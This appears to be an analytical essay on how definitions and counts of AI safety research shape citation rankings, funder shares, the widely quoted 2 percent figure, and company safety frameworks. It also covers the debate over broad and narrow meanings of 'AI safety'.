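A few papers can decide a citation ranking. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700, which would strengthen their conclusion by widening the companies' lead. A change this large from one paper also shows that the totals reflect a handful of very influential papers more than a steady output of research.

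### Who stands behind the papers

Tracked safety organisations or funders backed five of the nine safety papers at the three machine learning conferences in 2019, and 150 of 954 in 2026. Their share fell from 56 to 16 percent because most of the additional safety papers came from researchers with no such connection.

The 2019 share is a weak baseline because a single paper changes it by 11 percentage points. The list may also lack newer organisations, whose papers would be counted as independent. But even if the compilers had missed a third of the backed papers in 2026, their share would be only about 24 percent.

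Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, only about 5 percent of the total. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund with ten papers and the Future of Life Institute with eight. An acknowledgement doesn't show how large the grant was, or whether the researchers would have done the work without it.

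The boundary also affects how dominant a funder looks. If including fairness research doubled the number of papers, and Open Philanthropy had funded none of the added papers, its share of the total would fall by half even though its spending had not changed.

### What happened to the 2 percent figure

ETO gave its first estimate exclusively to Semafor, which reported that safety accounted for only 2 percent of AI research, with figures of 5 percent for papers by American authors and 1 percent for China. The article said that ETO had used a broad definition that went beyond existential risk, and that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy.

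The reporter used the figure to argue that politicians would achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. He wrote that unless academics got computing power, safety researchers would have to work for the companies that had it. He also gave the opposite reading, that 30,000 papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology. Readers could use the same count to conclude that there is too little research or plenty of it, depending on whether they look at the share or the total.

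DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) misstated the figure in its summary, changing "only 2%" to "less than 2%".

The most prominent policy use came in May 2024, when *Science* published a paper by 25 researchers. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) put safety research at an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, citing both ETO's almanac and the CSET study by Toner and Acharya. The range combines a broad count that includes bias research with a narrow one that covers three technical topics. The paper defines neither, so readers might easily mistake the range for the margin of error on a single measurement. One of the 25 researchers, Ashwin Acharya, had co-written the CSET study. The reference list shows that ETO's almanac was accessed on 12 February 2024, about two months before the press coverage, so the figure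 probably reached *Science* directly rather than through the press.

Bengio and colleagues then called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The two figures are hard to compare because one is a share of publications and the other a share of spending, and one experiment on a large model can cost more than a hundred theoretical papers. The research they wanted funded also includes reducing bias and defending against misuse, which goes well beyond the CSET topics. But their case for a third depends mainly on how severe they think the risks are, and would still hold if the true share were 8 percent.

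The University of Oxford (2024) repeated the range in a press release the next day as evidence that safety research was "seriously lacking". The passage again gave no definition. In these texts, the figure supports an appeal for money and regulation, but none of them shows that a government or company changed a budget because of it.

By 2026 people were using newer counts to make a different complaint, that researchers neglect particular harms even while safety research grows. *Brainrot* (2026) found over 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, or about 12 percent, up from about 600, or 9 percent, in 2022. It reported no papers on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI, and only two on addiction. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition gave 6.4 percent for 2025 at a partly overlapping set of conferences. Someone who wants more money for safety still has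 a reason to quote the old 2 percent, while someone who thinks the field has enough could quote 12 percent.

### The argument that a narrow definition confers power

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and called for a sociotechnical approach. Lazar's research group explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying a system's risks together with the social arrangements around it.

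The definition of AI safety can affect who gets funding. If a government sets aside a large sum for "AI safety" and its officials take that to mean technical work on future models, a researcher who studies how a welfare agency uses an algorithm may have nowhere to apply. But if a company dismisses its moderators and invests in alignment research in the same year, that doesn't prove it moved money from one group to the other. It might have dismissed the moderators anyway.

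*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, gives a fuller account of how one community gained influence. Its members sustain it through forums, forecasts, prize competitions, research papers and career advice. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, follow the forums, take career advice from the community and then build language models at a company. Many such careers place members in industry, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence debate even if no one consults a map of the field. Money helped too, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for research, media and new organisations.

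Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities. Researchers in AI ethics also have conferences, donors and former students in government, so a parallel study would be needed to show which of these gave the safety community an advantage.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru went further in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), claiming that effective altruism was driving the research agenda of AI. The conference data count against a simple version of this claim, since about five in six safety papers in 2026 had no tracked backing. They can't rule out that early grants made certain topics respectable and other researchers then took them up with funding from elsewhere. Testing that would mean tracing citations from the papers without tracked backing to the earlier funded ones.

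Strauss and colleagues blame companies' research priorities on commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk. They found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers, and 6 percent of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The keyword search behind these figures probably missed some work. Its terms for effects on behaviour, for instance, included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but nothing about loneliness or emotional dependence.

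The small gap between 4 and 6 percent is hard to explain by profit, because universities have no chatbot to sell. Strauss and colleagues answer that companies hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong, while outsiders have to work from news reports and a few released collections of chats. If they are right, calling post-deployment research "AI safety" would do little to help it, because academics would still need the data. They therefore recommend secure access for approved researchers and legal protection for companies that share data.

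Definitions have more direct consequences in AI companies' safety frameworks, which Silva and Oduro describe. These frameworks set thresholds at which a model requires extra safeguards. The thresholds mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most frameworks have none for racial discrimination. A company following such a framework would have to act on evidence that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but not on evidence that the model ranked Black job applicants lower. Exceptions include NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

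Silva and Oduro then looked for the same exclusion in research. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that their definition, which puts most bias research under ethics, contributes to this result, so they also checked the authors' own wording. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Several of the others had found that safety measures such as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English. An official who read only papers labelled "safety" would be unlikely to learn about this harm.

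The same data provide little evidence that safety research displaced published ethics research. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, their share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025, compared with 6.4 percent for safety. Ethics researchers may therefore have lost some prominence at those conferences without publishing less. Paper counts don't show how their budgets changed.

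### The case for keeping the field narrow

Defenders of a narrow field say separate problems need separate names. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants one term for preventing AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also thought that people worried about deepfakes should simply say "deepfakes".

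Albergotti also argued that the US agency for workplace safety would probably be worse at protecting people from physical harm if it had to prevent discrimination, retrain dismissed workers and cut carbon emissions as well. Someone who attended a federal advisory committee's discussion of the term "AI safety" feared that a wide definition would lead conservatives to see it as "woke AI", which could weaken support for work against bioweapons.

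These are good reasons for a specialised agency or grant programme to have a narrow remit. They apply less to a research database, which can label each subject separately.

Nelson disputed the history, telling Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had worked with a broad idea of safety from the start, and that the British AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical issues with future systems. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) gives some support for this. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* listed "Safe and Effective Systems" as its first principle, and Wang reads its idea of safety as broad enough to include discrimination. But Nelson had led the work on that document, so it's weak evidence of what other people meant. According to Albergotti, a small group worried about catastrophe had used "AI safety" as its own term for most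 of the previous decade, and people who studied bias had seen themselves as working in a different field.

Each side suspects the other of trying to take over the name. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who study bias wanted to broaden any term for preventing extinction in order to stop the effort. Nelson thought that some people wanted to narrow an established subject. Neither offered evidence of motive, and the disagreement would exist even if everyone were sincere.

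Some critics of the narrow AI safety field don't want the label even when it is defined broadly. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address the "full spectrum" of AI risk, including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this speech kept policymaking anchored to "safe AI". Such critics might not see being counted as safety researchers as a gain.

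### Do maps create authority or record it?

Organisations that already have money, staff and advanced models would lead many rankings however the mapper defined AI safety research. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a growing gap between industry and universities in funding, computing power and talent. Private investors had put more than $300 billion into American AI companies since 2013, while many universities' funding had declined in real terms. Outside researchers can study a company's private model only as far as the company allows.

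Resources don't fully explain why OpenAI, rather than a university, made the GPT breakthrough in 2018. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors, which a university laboratory could afford. The choice of research direction mattered at that stage, and the spending gap grew later.

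Mappers often say where their boundaries came from, and this is good evidence that authority shapes maps. Toner and Acharya took some of their keywords from an Open Philanthropy fellowship and a post by DeepMind researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from a list of safety laboratories that includes Anthropic, Google Research, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Silva and Oduro adopted the companies' definition to criticise it. When organisations on such lists look central to the field, part of their prominence comes from the mapper's decision to start with them.

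Funders can also set boundaries without consulting any map. In a funding call that closed in April 2025, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million over five months on research in areas it had listed with its technical advisers. The wording of that list probably mattered far more to applicants than ETO's definition did.

Some people commission maps of the field to guide spending. The research group Rethink Priorities asked Dickens for a quick survey to show where the next dollar or employee would reduce risk most. He reviewed 34 areas, identified 77 organisations and concluded that policy advocacy was neglected. The survey shows only that it was meant to guide spending. If a donor cited it when giving money to an advocacy group, that would be direct evidence that it redirected funds.

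The table grades the evidence for each link.

| Proposed link | Strength of the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary and counting rules change the ranking | Strong | Few mappers have changed one rule at a time |
| Rankings change who gets funding | Weak | No grant decision traced to a ranking |
| The 2 percent figure entered policy arguments | Strong | None for its use in *Science* |
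| The figure changed policy or budgets | Very weak | No decision traced to it |
| Companies' definitions decide which harms trigger safeguards | Moderate | Written rules may differ from what companies do |
| Existing authority shapes the maps | Strong for several maps | Size of the effect on each ranking unknown |

Pressure to base funding rules on these boundaries may grow. *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, calls for a dedicated, well-funded science of safe AI. A government that took this advice would have to decide which applicants were doing safety research, and a classifier or a list of leading institutions would be a tempting shortcut.

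Records from Coefficient Giving's call could help measure how a funder's choice of research areas affects who keeps working on a subject. A researcher with access to them could compare applications that reviewers rated equally good but that fell just inside or just outside the listed areas, and check which applicants were still working on the subject three years later.
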